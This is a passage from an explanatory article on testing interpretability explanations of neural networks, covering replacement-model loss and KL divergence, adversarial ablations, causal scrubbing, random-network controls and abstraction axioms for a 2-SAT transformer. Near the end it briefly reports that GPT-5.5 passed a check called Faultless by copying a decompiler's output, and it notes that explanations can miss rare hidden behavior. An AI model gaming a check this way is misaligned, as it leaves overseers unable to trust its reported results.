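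Checks like these are still uncommon in research on learned decompilers. Of the 116 machine-learning studies that Shimane and colleagues compared, 89 matched recovered items against a reference, 25 ran the recovered code, and six used equivalence proofs or similar formal checks, with some studies using more than one kind of evidence. The imbalance is partly reasonable because some recovered items, such as variable names, can't be run. Running the result was more common among the 26 studies that went all the way from binary to source code, 16 of which did so.

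### Loss, agreement and leftovers

Researchers who have built a replacement model can run it in place of the original, much as a toolmaker runs recompiled code. The most common measure is the increase in loss:

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Bushnaq and colleagues split a small language model's weights into thousands of simple pieces and report the loss for several versions of their replacement. They also worked out how much of its training the original model had needed to reach the same loss.

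| What runs | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All the pieces, without the leftover part of the weights | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| The same, with unimportant pieces randomly weakened | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only pieces with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only pieces with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

An increase of 0.01 cancels the progress that the original model made in the last 18% of its training. For comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues cite an experiment that replaced one layer of GPT-4 with a sparse autoencoder of 16 million latents and recovered 10% of the training. The two figures are only roughly comparable, because one model may have been trained more efficiently than the other.

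Loss can also hide disagreements. If a model answers the first 50 of 100 questions correctly and its replacement answers the last 50 correctly, they have the same score but never agree on which questions they get right. Researchers therefore also compare the outputs directly. They can count how often the two models choose the same next token, which Ameisen and colleagues' replacement did on only half of the test prompts. A finer measure is the KL divergence, which compares the probability *P*(*t*) that the original gives to each possible token *t* with the replacement's probability *Q*(*t*):

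$$D = \sum_t P(t)\,\ln\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

It is 0 if the two models give every token the same probability.

Some replacement models agree with the original by construction. The error terms in an attribution graph guarantee a match, so the match is not evidence for the graph. Researchers have to measure how much of the influence on the output passes through the error terms, because the graph does not explain that share.

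### Ablations chosen to do damage

Bushnaq and colleagues required the output to stay nearly the same whichever unimportant pieces were weakened or removed, which is a stricter test than weakening pieces at random. They checked this by searching for the most damaging combination, using gradients to increase the KL divergence at each step.

The last column of this table converts the divergence $D$ into $e^{-D}$, a typical ratio of the replacement's probability for a token to the original's.

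| Search steps | KL divergence | Typical ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| 40 | 1.35 | 0.26 |
| 80 | 3.84 | 0.02 |
| 160 | 25.3 | About 10^−11 |
| 320 | 40.2 | About 10^−18 |

The model's text still makes some sense after 20 steps, but after 160 the model gives almost no probability to the tokens that were likely under the original model. The supposedly unimportant pieces can therefore matter a great deal in combination. Testing with random ablations alone would have made this decomposition look much better.

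### Same outputs, different computation

A decompiler doesn't have to recover the original computation. It could correctly return either Godbolt's loop or the formula that clang put in its place, because both give the same result. Researchers who explain a neural network, however, usually can't prove that their explanation gives the right output on every input. They also need evidence that it describes the steps the network takes, because an explanation that only matches the outputs they tested may fail on other inputs.

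Méloux and colleagues give a minimal example in which correct outputs are not enough to choose between explanations. A network has one input *X*, which is 0 or 1. Two parts, *A* and *B*, each copy *X*, and the output is 1 if either part is 1. One explanation is that only *A* produces the output, another is that only *B* does, and a third is that both do.

| | *X* = 0 | *X* = 1 | *X* = 0, *A* forced to 1 | *X* = 0, *B* forced to 1 |
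|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only *A* | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Only *B* | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All three explanations are right on every possible input. Preferring the simplest one would rule out the correct explanation and leave the other two tied. The last two columns show which explanation is correct. They contain interchange interventions, which are activation patches whose results the explanation has to predict.

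Causal scrubbing, which researchers at Redwood Research introduced in 2022, tests an explanation by making every swap that should be harmless if the explanation is correct. For example, if an attention head detects only whether a noun is plural, the researcher can replace its activation with one from any other sentence with a plural noun, and the model should do the task about as well as before. In the small network, the "only *B*" explanation implies that *A* can take its value from any input. If 0 and 1 are equally common, then on a quarter of trials *X* is 0 but the replacement value of *A* is 1. The output is wrong on those trials, so the explanation fails the test.

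An uninformative explanation can still pass this test. If it treats every detail of the input as relevant to every part of the network, it allows no swaps and can't fail. Méloux and colleagues also warn that two incompatible explanations can score equally well on interchange interventions. They knew which interventions would distinguish the candidates in the small network, but researchers would first have to find those interventions in a large one.

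### Random networks as a control

Méloux and colleagues, who warn that interpretability methods can produce plausible explanations of random networks, also describe a simple way to check for this. A researcher runs the whole analysis on the trained network and then on *B* copies with random weights. The probability of getting such a good result by chance is estimated as

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random copies that score at least as well}}{B + 1}$$

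With 100 copies, the smallest possible value is about 0.01. Even 20 copies are enough to get below the usual threshold of 0.05.

The researchers tried this with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a property from a network's activations. They trained probes on each layer of the language model BERT to tell whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer, but they did not do significantly better at any layer than probes trained on copies of BERT with random weights. A probe can succeed on a random network because different words still produce different activations, so the probe itself can learn which words are negative.

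The results were better for two other properties. Probes for parts of speech did better on BERT's middle layers than on those of the random copies. In another experiment, the researchers predicted the latitude and longitude of places from a small model's activations for place names. The model's word vectors alone accounted for about 45% of the variation, and they still accounted for about 38% after passing through layers with random weights. Much of the geographical structure is therefore already in the word vectors, but the trained layers add some, since they did significantly better than the random ones by the end of the network.

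Comparing with random networks is a weak test. It can show that a finding depends on training, but not which of two explanations is correct when both fit the trained network.

### Axioms for an approximate explanation

*Mechanistically Interpreting a Transformer-based 2-SAT Solver* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2024) sets out conditions that an explanation of a whole network should satisfy. The idea comes from abstract interpretation, a branch of program analysis that replaces exact values with simpler descriptions, as value-set analysis does for registers.

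They divide the network into parts, usually layers, and write the explanation as a program with one step for each part. A function α translates the network's activations into the readable symbols that the program uses, and a function γ translates symbols back into activations. An explanation must then pass four tests at every step *i*, each on at least a share 1 − ε of inputs:

| Axiom | What the researcher runs | What has to match |
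|---|---|---|
| 1 | The program's first *i* steps | The network's translated activations after part *i* |
| 2 | Only step *i*, starting from the network's own activations | The network's translated activations after part *i* |
| 3 | The program's first *i* steps, then the rest of the network | The network's final answer |
| 4 | The network with only part *i* replaced by step *i* | The network's final answer |

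In symbols, if *z* stands for the network's activations before part $t_i$, and $h_i$ is the matching step of the program, the second axiom is

$$\Pr\big[\alpha_i(t_i(z)) = h_i(\alpha_{i-1}(z))\big] \ge 1-\varepsilon$$

The first and third axioms are there because errors can build up across steps. Ten steps that are each right on 99% of inputs could together be right on only 90%, if each step fails on different inputs. Palumbo and colleagues point out that the well-known analysis of the clock-arithmetic network tested each step separately, as in the second and fourth axioms, but did not test how errors accumulate.

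They tried the axioms on a two-layer transformer trained on a logic puzzle called 2-SAT. Each puzzle is a list of conditions with two terms, such as "*a* or *b*" and "*b* or not *c*", and the model has to determine whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. On puzzles with ten conditions and at most five variables, it was right 99.76% of the time. Its first layer collects the two terms of each condition in one place, and its second layer evaluates the possible combinations of true and false, of which there are at most 32. It doesn't use the known fast method for 2-SAT, which follows chains of implications such as "if *b* is false, *a* must be true".

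Both methods solve every puzzle correctly, so a researcher who compared only final answers could easily have mistaken the model's method for the textbook one. The first two axioms can distinguish the methods because they also compare intermediate results. Palumbo and colleagues present evidence that their explanation satisfies all four axioms.

The axioms are weaker than the abstract interpretation that inspired them. Value-set analysis guarantees that a register never holds a value outside the set it computes. An explanation that satisfies the axioms may be wrong on a share ε of inputs, and the axioms don't identify which ones. Researchers also estimate ε from a sample. If they find no mismatch on 1,000 random inputs, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.3%, but only for inputs of the same kind.

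### Recompiling an explanation

The third axiom is the closest equivalent to recompilation for a network. A researcher writes the explanation as code, replaces the first few layers with it, and runs the rest of the model on its output. If the code can replace every layer, it is a complete decompilation.

A test of an explanation has to stop it from copying the network. GPT-5.5 satisfied Faultless by copying the decompiler's output, and a replacement model with error terms copies whatever it fails to explain. Researchers therefore also need a measure of simplicity, like the compression score that Efe and colleagues used for chips. DeCompCert's exact check relies on CompCert turning a given program into the same instructions every time. Neural networks have no equivalent check because no standard procedure turns an explanation into the weights that training produced.

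How much error is acceptable depends on what the explanation is for. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest requiring it to hold for the ablations researchers are likely to make in practice, on the inputs they are likely to use. This seems right for changing how a model chooses pronouns, but it is not enough for ruling out hidden behavior. An explanation that is right on 99.9% of prompts could miss something the model does on one prompt in 10,000, and the average loss would hardly change. The wrapped sum in the buffer check is an error of this kind, because ordinary requests never trigger it but an attacker can choose one that does.
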